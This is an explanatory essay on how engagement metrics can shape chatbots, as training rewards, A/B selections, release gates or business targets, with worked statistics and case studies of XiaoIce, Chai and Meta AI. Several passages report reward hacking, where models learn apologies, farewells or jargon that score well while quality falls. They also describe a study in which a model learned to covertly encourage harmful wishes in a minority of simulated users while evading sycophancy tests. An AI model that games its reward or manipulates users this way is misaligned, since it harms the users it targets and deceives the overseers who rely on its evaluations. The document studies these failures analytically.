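# Limits of inferring chatbot training objectives from leaks, lawsuits and press accounts

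## The different ways an engagement number can be used in making a chatbot

Widely used chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta AI, run on large language models, which first learn to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing (pre-training). The developer then trains the model to answer questions and follow instructions (post-training), and often does more of this training when updating the chatbot. The developer also tracks how much people use the product through engagement metrics, such as the length of a session, the number of messages a person sends, the number of people who use the product on a given day (daily active users), or the share of users who come back within a stated period (return rate).

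Critics often say that a chatbot is "optimized for engagement," which may well be true of a given product. But the phrase could describe very different situations, so anyone checking the claim has to ask which metric it refers to, what the company did with that metric, and which version of the model was involved.

The meaning of a claim about engagement depends on the metric and the model version. In its principles for advertising, OpenAI denies that it optimizes for time spent in ChatGPT, but in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) it writes that it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Both statements can be true, since minutes and return visits are different numbers, but someone who has read both still does not know what OpenAI does with the return visits. The model name GPT-4o covered five major updates in about a year, each with new post-training,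 according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), so a statement that is true of one update can be false of the next.

### One update from start to finish

How a company uses a metric is harder to determine, but following a single update helps. After OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, it described the steps it had taken.

Developers start with a pre-trained base model and fine-tune it by training it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. An engagement metric can already affect this stage through the choice of examples. A team that takes its examples from real chats can keep the long chats and discard the short ones.

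Then comes reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt and writes answers, software scores them, and a change to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually has several parts. OpenAI mentions correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its Model Spec (the company's public document on how its models should behave) and whether users like the answer. In the simplest arrangement the total is a weighted sum,

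R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where each r is one reward signal and each w sets how much that signal counts. An engagement metric can be one of the r's, though hardly in raw form. In an ordinary training run there is no user at the other end who could stay or leave, so the developer needs a reward model, a second model that predicts the score from the text. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's character chatbots, give a mathematical version of the same reason: nobody can differentiate a count of user behaviour with respect to a model's parameters, so they train stand-in models that supply a usable score.

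A team can finish this stage with several candidates that differ in their data or their reward weights. It then tests them offline, on stored prompts without live users. These tests cover mathematics, coding, safety and general chat, and they can include engagement only as a prediction. Such predictions can be accurate, at least for ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart emoji that Meta AI users can attach to an answer. For each of ten versions of the chatbot, they averaged the model's scores over 10,000 fixed prompts. They found a correlation of 0.95 between these averages and the change in hearts during live tests. They recommend using the score as a check before release, alongside checks for qualities such as safety and factuality.

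In the live test, or A/B test, a small group of users gets the candidate model while another group keeps the current one. Nie and colleagues typically give each group 10% of traffic and read the result after a week. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and "usage patterns", which could cover most engagement metrics. People then decide whether to launch the candidate. After launch, they keep monitoring the metrics, and the company may return to the old model if one is bad. The new conversations are also used for the next update, so a metric that wasn't used in this round of training can still be used in the next.

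### Gates, selections, rewards and targets

An engagement metric is a training reward when it is used to score the model's answers during reinforcement learning. It is used for A/B selection when a company gives different candidate versions to different groups of users and keeps the one with the better number. It is a release gate when a finished candidate must meet a condition on the metric before launch. It can also be a business target, a company goal that doesn't specify how to reach it. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* presents record weekly and daily user numbers as business results and attributes the growth to computing power, research, products and monetization together. A company can try to raise numbers like these by cutting prices or making the app faster, without using them to train the model.

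A gate and A/B selection are easy to confuse because both can use the same test. Suppose three candidates change the return rate by −2%, +0.1% and +3%. A gate that rejects any drop of more than 1% removes the first candidate but does not rank the other two, so the team can pick the more accurate one even if it brings fewer people back. A/B selection on return rate picks the +3% candidate. A company can also do both, using the gate to drop the −2% candidate and then choosing between the other two on return rate.

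*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's formal rules for using metrics to judge product changes. A change must improve a success metric and must not worsen a guardrail metric by more than a set margin. Let δ be the true difference between the new version and the current one, and m the largest loss the experimenters will tolerate. They must reject the hypothesis that δ ≤ 0 for a success metric, but only that δ ≤ −m for a guardrail. In the paper's example, a change is supposed to raise minutes of music, and podcast minutes are the guardrail, so that music does not grow at the expense of podcasts. The guardrail is a gate in the sense used here, while the success metric is closer to A/B selection, with the current version as the rival candidate. Spotify also checks every success and guardrail metric for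 deterioration, so the same metric is regularly used in more than one way.

In practice, launch requirements can be flexible. *AgentX* (2026) describes automated experiments on industrial recommender systems (software that chooses which posts or products to show). A change that breaches a guardrail in these experiments goes to human review, and it can still go ahead if its benefit is large enough. So even if a document calls a metric a "launch condition", managers may be able to waive it.

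When a company selects which version of a product to launch, the number it tests is often a substitute for the one it cares about. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compares launch rules at Netflix using 123 past A/B tests that all aimed to improve engagement. Netflix then adopted a new substitute metric, a weighted combination of several others. An outsider who asks whether Netflix "selects for retention" may therefore be told that it doesn't, which would be misleading.

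### A thumbs-up is not a return visit

A user rating is an explicit judgement of an answer, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, and it measures approval. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* treats thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an ordinary part of shaping a model. This is not clearly an admission about engagement, because approval and engagement seem only weakly related.

Han and colleagues checked it on Meta AI. They counted a user as retained if the person was active between days 8 and 14 after first use, and they controlled for things like the number of prompts on day one. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of answers that got a heart went with 8% higher odds of retention. For thumbs-up the figure was 5%. To see how little that is, suppose that 30% of users come back. Odds 8% higher would make it about 31.6%. And ten points is a huge rise, since only about 0.1%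 of messages received a heart at all. (This is also a correlation. People who already like the product may simply hand out more hearts.)

Training on ratings can work against longer conversations. When Han and colleagues gave predicted hearts a large weight in training, the share of answers that contained "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. This is probably because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat.

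The choice among signals of continued use and mood also matters. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues trained several classifiers on logged chats with Meta's older BlenderBot to pick the best of 20 sampled answers. The share of controversial answers rose from 17% to 24.5% when the signal was whether the user replied, but fell from 17% to 8.5% when the signal was a joyful reply of at least five words.

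Engagement metrics also differ from each other. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, a paper from the chatbot company Chai Research, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) define mean conversation length as the average number of user messages per session, and day-X retention as the fraction of users active on the Xth day after their first conversation. Conversation length can be measured within hours, whereas day-30 retention takes a month, during which each test group has to stay on the same chatbot. Nie and colleagues measure breadth and depth separately. Breadth is the share of periods in the test window in which a user was active, averaged over all users. Depth is total use, averaged only over users who were active at all. A model that makes a few devoted users chat much longer would raise depth but could leave breadth unchanged.

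With the metrics and the roles apart, a claim about engagement needs a place in a grid. Here are four invented sentences of the kind that might turn up in a memo or an interview:

- A: "We scored every practice answer by the predicted chance that the user would come back tomorrow."
- B: "Of the four candidates, we launched the one whose testers had the longest sessions."
- C: "An update can't go out if its thumbs-up rate is more than a point below the current model's."
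- D: "We want 20% more daily users by the end of the year."

| Metric | Training reward | A/B selection | Release gate | Business target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session or conversation length | | B | | |
| Return rate | A | | | |
| Daily active users | | | | D |
| User rating (not an engagement metric) | | | C | |

A journalist could report A, B or D as "optimized for engagement", and a careless one could report C that way too. Some of the empty cells are harder to fill than others. Daily active users, for example, are counted for a whole product, not a single answer, so a developer would have to turn the count into something like A before training on it. One metric can also fill several cells. In one paper, the hearts on Meta AI were a training reward, a proposed gate and the measure used in an A/B test. Showing that a company used a metric in one role therefore doesn't show that it avoided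 the others.

### Cases that fall between the roles

A company can use an engagement number to choose training examples. Nie and colleagues adjusted their training data to hold a planned mix of short and long conversations. They also trained a model to predict whether the user would send another message within ten minutes, and used its predictions to help rank sampled answers. The best answers became examples for fine-tuning. The researchers kept the predictions out of reinforcement learning because they found such signals too easy for the chatbot to exploit. Choosing examples this way is not a training reward by the definition above, but it is closer to one than to a gate because the metric changes what the chatbot learns. An accurate description would be that the company chose training examples partly by predicting whether users would continue the conversation.

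Irvine and colleagues trained a separate reward model and left the chat model's parameters unchanged. They labelled an answer as engaging if the user sent enough further messages after it, and trained the reward model on those labels. At each turn, the chatbot drafted several answers and showed the user the one the reward model scored as most likely to keep them talking. It is therefore roughly right to describe the product as "trained for engagement", but wrong to describe the chat model that way, because only the reward model was trained on conversation length.

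A reward model could also predict return visits. This is an established idea in recommender systems. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) lists predicting a user's future return among existing approaches to retention. If a chatbot developer used such a prediction to score answers, it would count as a training reward with return rate as the metric, because the predictor learned from return visits. A spokesperson could still truthfully say that no user's actual return visit entered the training run. It is less clear how well this would work. Han and colleagues suggest retention as a signal worth trying but warn that very long-term signals are much harder to model than hearts.

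The hardest case to classify is probably a team tuning its reward weights until it wins the A/B test. Suppose the rewards cover only helpfulness and safety, and the team trains five models with different weightings, keeps the one that brings back the most users, and starts again from there. A log of the reward signals would contain no engagement metric, even though the return rate determined how much helpfulness and safety count. Nie and colleagues chose a training method in this way. They trained the same starting model with two reinforcement learning methods and switched to the one that gave 1.52% more breadth in an A/B test. This is A/B selection applied to training recipes. With enough rounds it may come to resemble a training reward, and how closely depends on how many candidates the team compares and how often.

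### When a piece of evidence bears on the role

Since one metric can have so many uses, evidence that a company cares about engagement does not go very far. The rule for grading it is simple: a piece of evidence bears on the role only if it would be less likely under another role. The usual way to express this is a likelihood ratio,

LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂),

the probability of the evidence E if hypothesis H₁ is true, divided by its probability if H₂ is true. As Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* explains, the evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes it more likely, and the ratio gives the strength. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the ratio gives the odds after it. Legal scholars have analysed evidence at trial with this kind of probability theory since at least 1970, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*.

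The comparison is always between two hypotheses, and Skillful Reasoning's *Probabilistic Models of Evidence* warns that it can go wrong if both can be true at once. Here, "conversation length was a training reward" and "conversation length decided the A/B tests" could both be true. So let H₁ be that conversation length was a training reward, whatever else it was used for, and let H₂ be that it decided A/B tests and was never a training reward.

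Suppose that a chatbot ends nearly every answer with a question to the user, and that the probability of this is 0.6 under H₁ and 0.5 under H₂ (the figures here are invented). The ratio is 1.2, so a person who began at even odds would end at about 55% for H₁. A leaked training file that gives a conversation-length score a positive weight would be much stronger evidence. Such leaks are rare even if H₁ is true, so their probability might be 0.03, but under H₂ the file would have to be a forgery or come from an abandoned experiment, and the probability might be 0.0003. The ratio is then 100, and the same person would end at about 99%. A memo asking for more daily users is about as likely under H₁ as under H₂, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds stay about even.

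## How much a release gate, an A/B choice and a training reward can each change a model

How far an engagement metric can change a model depends partly on how the metric is used. In an invented example, 50% of a chatbot's users come back within a week, and the company has built several candidates for its next update. The engineers had other aims, such as better coding, so the average candidate does not change the return rate. The candidates' true effects on that rate follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so about two thirds of them fall within 0.3 points of zero.

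The company can't see these true effects, so it gives each candidate to 62,500 users and counts how many return. The standard error of a share p measured on n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.25/62,500) = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. For simplicity, we assume the company knows the current model's return rate exactly, because almost everyone uses that model. The noise adds to the variance, so the measured effects have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36 points, compared with 0.3 for the true effects.

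Part of any good result is therefore luck. If a candidate comes out m points ahead of the current model, the best estimate of its true lead is

m × 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.69m.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply the same formula to imperfect reward scores. They interpret it to mean that some of the optimization improves what the score is meant to measure, while the rest only selects for noise.

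### Gates and A/B choices on the same test

Take a loose gate that blocks a candidate only if its measured return rate falls by more than 0.5 points. It stops about 8% of candidates. For a threshold c, the average measured effect of the candidates that pass is

s × φ(c/s) / (1 − Φ(c/s)),

where s is the 0.36 from above, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. With c = −0.5 this comes to 0.06 points, and shrinking it by 0.69 leaves a true gain of about 0.04. A strict gate that demands a measured improvement (c = 0) stops half the candidates, and those that pass are truly better by 0.20 points on average.

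A/B selection needs a different calculation, because the company keeps only the largest of several measurements. For n draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum is

n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx.

Any of the n draws could be the largest, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all the others fall below x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives a more general formula. For five draws, the expected maximum is 1.16. So the best of five candidates has an expected measured lead of 1.16 × 0.36 ≈ 0.42 points and an expected true lead of about 0.29 points.

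| Rule | Average measured effect (points) | Average true effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate: block measured falls of more than 0.5 points | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Gate: demand a measured improvement | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| A/B choice: best of 3 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| A/B choice: best of 5 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| A/B choice: best of 10 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| A/B choice: best of 100 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The gate figures are averages over the models that pass. If the company keeps its current model whenever a candidate fails, the gain per attempt is only 0.10 points with the strict gate and still about 0.04 with the loose one. The figures also depend on how well the company knows the current model's return rate. Han and colleagues compared test groups of equal size on Meta AI and counted the error in both. Doing the same here changes the two gate figures to 0.05 and 0.17.

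The strict release gate changes the model about as much as choosing the best of three candidates, so knowing whether a measure served as a gate, an A/B choice or a training reward gives only a rough idea of how much it changed the model. Adding candidates increases the effect, but by less each time. Going from ten candidates to a hundred adds a quarter of a point and requires 6.25 million test users.

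The gap between the last two columns is known as the winner's curse. In the Meta paper *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) write that experiments selected for launch often overstate their effects, especially when the tests are small. A leaked internal slide that credits the new model with 0.42 extra points would accurately report the test result, but the real gain would probably be closer to 0.29.

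### Repeating the choice over many updates

Companies update chatbots often, so gains of 0.29 points can add up. Suppose the company repeats the best-of-five choice every month and builds each new set of candidates from the last winner. After twelve rounds, it has gained about 3.5 points, and the return rate is 53.5%. Twelve rounds of the loose gate add about half a point. If the company instead tested sixty candidates all at once, it would gain only about 0.6 points, because no candidate would be built from an earlier winner.

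The 3.5 points depend on three generous assumptions. Each set of candidates must vary as much as the one before it, the new candidates must on average keep all of the last winner's gain, and the gains must add up. If January's and February's winners both do better because they are more cheerful, the second gain may be smaller than it appears in the test, and users may tire of the cheerfulness.

Keeping the gain is probably the hardest part, since a company that moves to a new base model has to redo much of its post-training. Say that half of the accumulated gain disappears at every update. The total after k rounds is then

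Gₖ = 0.5 Gₖ₋₁ + 0.29,

which never gets above 0.58 points, however long the company continues. Repeated selection can therefore be a strong force or a weak one, and the number of A/B tests alone doesn't settle which.

### What a reward does to a single answer

With a training reward, the developer doesn't have to wait for a good candidate to turn up. A standard way of writing the goal of reinforcement learning is to look for the model π that maximizes

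E[w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first part is the expected weighted reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, and the number β sets how strong the penalty is. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the new model's answers.

This problem has an exact solution. If R is the total weighted reward, the best model gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

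π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves this in a few lines by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, and describes the result as the starting model "exponentially" tilted by the reward. The formula long predates chatbots. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution.

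Suppose that a reward model predicts whether the user will return, and that it scores an answer 1 point higher if the answer closes with an offer to continue ("Shall I turn this into a plan for the week?"). All other rewards are equal. With a weight of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of such an answer, relative to one without the offer, by exp(0.2 × 1/0.1) = e² ≈ 7.4. If the starting model closed 5% of its answers this way, the trained model does so in about 28%. Halving β raises this to 74%. But with a weight of 0.02 and β back at 0.1, it is only 6%, so a training reward can also have little effect. Someone who learns that an engagement metric was among the rewards still needs the weight, the β and the scale of the scores to estimate how much it changed the model.

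A/B selection affects the same habit much less. Suppose the candidates make the closing offer in 5% of their answers on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the correlation between this rate and their true effect on the return rate is 0.5, which is fairly high. The winner out of five then lies about half a standard deviation above the average, because 0.5 × (0.3/0.36) × 1.16 ≈ 0.48, so the company ships a model that makes the offer in about 5.5% of its answers. The rest of the winner's lead comes from other things it does well and from luck.

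The difference comes from what each method compares. An A/B test compares finished models and gives each a single score, even though each model has thousands of habits. Reinforcement learning scores individual answers to prompts, so it can strengthen one habit and leave the others alone. Han and colleagues trained for around 10,000 steps of 128 examples, keeping the best of four sampled answers for each prompt. That is more than a million choices, though only some of them used predicted hearts. They then compared three models in a live test.

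Selection also can't introduce a behaviour that no candidate has, whereas training on a reward can make a behaviour common even if the starting model almost never shows it, provided that it appears at least occasionally during training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, in which the worst answer scores highest but the starting model gives it only 2% of the time. The reward looks sensible on ordinary answers because it ranks the better of the two common ones higher, but strong training still shifts the model towards the worst answer. The system that Irvine and colleagues built at Chai falls between selection and reward training, because it judges single answers but can only choose among a few drafts.

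However, a method that can change a model more doesn't necessarily do more harm. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) compares training a model's weights with choosing among its outputs and with editing its prompt. He argues that a method may move a model far from its starting point in a direction where the score is accurate, while a small change can be enough to exploit a flaw in the score close to the start.

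### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model only predicts what people want, so training on it can produce answers that score well but that people don't want. Researchers call this reward over-optimization, and the calculations for A/B tests leave it out.

Gao and colleagues measured it with a trick. Asking humans to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For picking the best of n sampled answers, the gold score followed

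R = d(a − b·d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The peak lies at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance all of the improvement is gone. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the last d. A KL penalty didn't help much, as it had roughly the same effect as stopping the training earlier.

Noise alone can't explain the fall. In the example with five candidates, noise shrinks the gain from 0.42 to 0.29 but never makes it negative, and Gao and colleagues make the same point about their formula. They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in all its training examples, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

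Later work found the problem in other setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same kind of curve to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, and the language model apologized more and more until training collapsed.

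The decline can also begin very early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a model as it is trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a developer who took a small KL divergence as proof that little had changed would have missed the drop in accuracy. Eighty-four questions is a small sample, but by the end of training the model had lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on a larger set of 320, and its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

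More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the whole process as choosing among draws from a normal distribution, with noisy feedback, which is close to the problem of the five candidates. They show that the true gain is at most σ√(2K), where σ is the spread in answer quality and K is the permitted divergence. The number of human comparisons, M, sets a second limit, which grows roughly with √(log M). In their experiments, which again used a large reward model in place of humans, the best achievable gain followed this pattern closely as M rose from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), regularly retraining the reward model on fresh feedback also slows over-optimization, but with diminishing gains.

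A chatbot trained on predicted return visits could end up with fewer returning users than one the company chose in a live A/B test on return rate. The test counts users who actually came back, whereas training can exploit errors in the reward model's predictions of who will. The farewells that Meta's chatbot learned from predicted heart reactions are a mild version of this problem, since they closed conversations that users might have continued.

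### The objection that every role pushes towards engagement

A critic of these companies might say the distinction has little practical importance, because a gate, an A/B choice and a reward all favour models that bring people back, and the company profits each time. A user who stays up all night with a flattering chatbot hardly cares how it became flattering. Some of the numbers above support this view, since a year of A/B choices can change a model more than a reward with a tiny weight.

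The critic is right about the direction. But the roles of release gate, A/B choice and training reward are not interchangeable, because which one a company used matters in other ways.

Training a model on scores for individual conversations can teach it to behave harmfully towards only some users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model trained on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from hints in the conversation and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed nothing unusual. The users were simulated and the researchers designed the situations to bring out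 such behaviour, so the result doesn't show how common it is in real products.

An A/B test would be unlikely to produce the same result. One of the candidate models would already have to treat that 2% of users differently. Even if one did, and this raised those users' return rate by 10 points, the overall rate would rise by only 0.2 points. That is no more than the measurement error of a single test group, so if the company launched that model, it would be mostly by luck.

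The remedy also differs. When a gate or an A/B choice lets a bad model through, the company can return to the previous model and change its launch rule. Fixing a bad reward requires changing the training itself, and the reward's effects may already be in the data for the next model. OpenAI had a harmless case of this with a reward unrelated to engagement. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins, and the company traced this to the training of a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that one reward signal scored answers with such creatures above otherwise similar answers. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed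 the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and employees who tested it noticed the goblins straight away.

The three methods also differ in what a developer could have foreseen. Rewarding predicted return visits encourages whatever behavior raises the prediction, and researchers have published warnings about this since at least 2022. The developer may not guess which trick the model will learn, but can expect it to learn one. A developer who only blocks updates that lose many users has much less reason to expect a more flattering model. With A/B selection, it depends on what the company looked at. The company had the winning model before launch and could have checked how it behaved, though the test result alone wouldn't have explained why people came back.

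### Where selection turns into training

The critic has a good point about repeated selection, because scoring whole models often enough can shape one in detail. Evolution strategies train models almost entirely this way. The developer makes many copies of a model, adds small random changes to each copy's parameters, and gives each copy one overall score. The developer then moves the original model's parameters towards the changes that scored well, and repeats. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) found that this works on models with billions of parameters, which researchers had long assumed was hopeless because each step would take thousands of copies. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) puts the number at just 30.

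Evolution strategies would be very slow with live users. Thirty copies with 62,500 users each need about 1.9 million people per step, and if each step takes a week, a hundred steps take almost two years. A developer in a hurry would score the copies with a reward model instead, which would effectively make the engagement metric a training reward. Even then, evolution strategies and reinforcement learning may fail in different ways. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* reports that models trained with evolution strategies kept behaving reasonably, whereas those trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless the researchers added a penalty.

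A company can bring A/B results into training more quickly by using them to tune the reward weights. Suppose one of the rewards is a prediction of whether users will like the answer, and flattering answers score 1 point higher on it. The company trains one model with a weight of 0.1 on this reward and another with 0.2, both with a β of 0.1, and keeps the one that brings more people back. If 5% of the starting model's answers were flattering, the first version flatters in about 12.5% of its answers and the second in about 28%. A single choice between two models is a very weak form of selection by the earlier arithmetic, but these two differ so much in how often they flatter that choosing the second over the first more than doubles the flattery.

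## Chatbots whose developers published how engagement data was used

Developers have published technical papers on how they used engagement data for four chatbots: Microsoft's XiaoIce, the companion app Chai, the assistant Meta AI, and the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The papers indicate roughly how much a developer has to publish before an outsider can tell what role a metric played. They also show that "optimize" can be misleading even when engineers use it.

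### XiaoIce's goal and its training

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a companion, and by 2018 it had attracted 660 million users. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) write in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that they "optimize XiaoIce for long-term user engagement", which they measure in conversation turns per session. They frame the task as a mathematical decision problem. At each turn, the chatbot observes the state of the conversation, chooses an answer or a skill (such as telling a story), and receives a reward from the user's response. The aim is to find the selection rule that maximizes the expected number of turns. This description alone would suggest that conversation length was a training reward.

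The chapters on how Microsoft built XiaoIce describe something else. XiaoIce had many separate parts, and the team trained most of them on other things. The neural network that wrote new answers learned to imitate recorded conversations, by maximizing

(1/M) Σ log p(Rᵢ | Qᵢ, uᵢ, vᵢ),

where Q is a user's message, R is the recorded reply, u and v describe the user and XiaoIce's persona, and M is the number of examples. The number of turns appears nowhere in this formula.

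A second program, trained on 50,000 hand-labelled dialogues, ranked the candidate answers. Labellers scored an answer 0 if it would probably end the conversation, 1 if it would probably keep it going, and 2 if it would probably drive it forward. The ranker therefore learned from people's guesses about whether users would keep talking, and no one checked those guesses against what users did. The part that decided when to change the subject also learned from hand-labelled dialogues, and most of the 230 skills followed hand-written rules. Zhou and colleagues mention joint training with reinforcement learning only at the end, as future work.

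Conversation length did matter in the A/B tests. In a month-long test, the subject-changing part added half a turn per session. But a new module for recognizing users' emotions did not significantly change the number of turns, and Microsoft released it anyway. The paper justifies the module by the growth in active users on the social network Weibo, from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. It gives no figure for a comparison group, so some of this may have been ordinary growth. Microsoft also made users take a break after 30 minutes for their health, which suggests that it did not care only about turns per session. A later survey, *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), more accurately describes turns per session as XiaoIce's main measure of long-term engagement.

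XiaoIce's skill of commenting on pictures is the one exception, because engagement data provided the labels. The team trained this skill on 28 million images with six comments each. Software rated the better comments by how often users had followed them up in the logs, and random comments got a 0. The claim that "Microsoft trained XiaoIce on engagement" is therefore true of the picture comments but not of the main chat components.

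### Choosing answers by whether the user will keep talking

Chai used similar labels for its whole chatbot. Irvine and colleagues started with GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a much smaller reward model on logged chats. In the basic version, they labeled the last K answers of every conversation 0 and all earlier answers 1. With K = 2, an answer counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it.

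Irvine and colleagues considered using this reward model to train the chatbot itself by reinforcement learning, but for speed they only used it to pick among the chatbot's drafts, usually four at a time. One of their experiments supports this account. They attached the reward model to Pygmalion, a version of GPT-J that another group had fine-tuned. Without the reward model, Pygmalion's conversations were 16.4% longer than those of Chai's own chatbot. Adding the reward model to Chai's chatbot made conversations 36.9% longer, and adding it to Pygmalion brought the total gain to 54.3%, almost exactly the sum of the two, so the reward model added about the same amount with either chatbot. However, the researchers planned to fine-tune the chatbot on user conversations later, so the paper doesn't show how Chai trained its next models.

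The paper also gives the team's rule for selecting reward models. The team first tested each new model for about twelve hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions. If the model lengthened conversations more than the previous best one, it moved on to a 30-day test with at least 10,000 new users per group. This is A/B selection on conversation length, though the team didn't always choose the option that made conversations longest. Drafting 16 answers instead of four made them another 13.6% longer, but the team stayed with four because of the cost and delay.

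In one 30-day test, they compared three reward models with the plain chatbot:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points. None of these reward models was trained on return visits, yet retention rose in all three groups, and it rose least in the group with the longest conversations. Someone who saw only the 30% gain in retention might well wrongly guess that Chai had trained a model to predict return visits, because a metric can improve in a test without being the label used in training.

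The preprint is unfinished in places, with "X%" where some results should be. Its abstract claims that conversations became up to 70% longer, but none of the tables contains a gain that large. (The largest gain in the tables, 50.9%, combined with the 13.6% from drafting more answers would come to about 71%, which may be where the claim comes from.)

### Hearts and human rankings as rewards

Meta AI is the clearest case of user behaviour as a training reward, although the behaviour was a rating, the heart that users could give an answer. Han and colleagues used a million answers from real chats, a tenth of which had received a heart, to train a reward model that predicted hearts. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 in the first, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Each reward model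 scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the weights seem to have set how much training went to each goal more than how scores were combined for a single answer.

In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The paper's calculation corresponds to about 1,000 hearts per million prompts for the version without the new reward, 1,097 for the middle one and 1,280 for the strongest, gains of 9.7% and 28%. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while a single user can leave many hearts.

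Alongside these gains, the helpfulness score fell by 4% in the middle version and by 16% in the strongest, and safety scores fell too. Both versions became more cheerful. The strongest sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. In the training data, messages with the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

Han and colleagues describe the middle version as a healthy balance, but their results don't show which version, if any, Meta launched. We know that hearts were a reward and that an A/B test counted them, but not whether Meta used the test to decide anything.

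The team chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention. So retention helped determine what to reward, although the reward model received no data on return visits.

For its characters, Meta used a different kind of reward. Nie and colleagues showed trained annotators two answers to the same message and asked which was more engaging. They then trained a reward model r on these choices, so that the predicted probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is

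P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If one answer scores a point higher than another, annotators should prefer it about 73% of the time. This score was the main reward in reinforcement learning. It reflects the annotators' opinions about what would engage somebody else, so it is neither an engagement metric nor a user rating. Those opinions were also hard to predict, since the latest reward model agreed with the annotators on 75% of pairs from stored conversations but on only 65% of pairs from the annotators' own chats.

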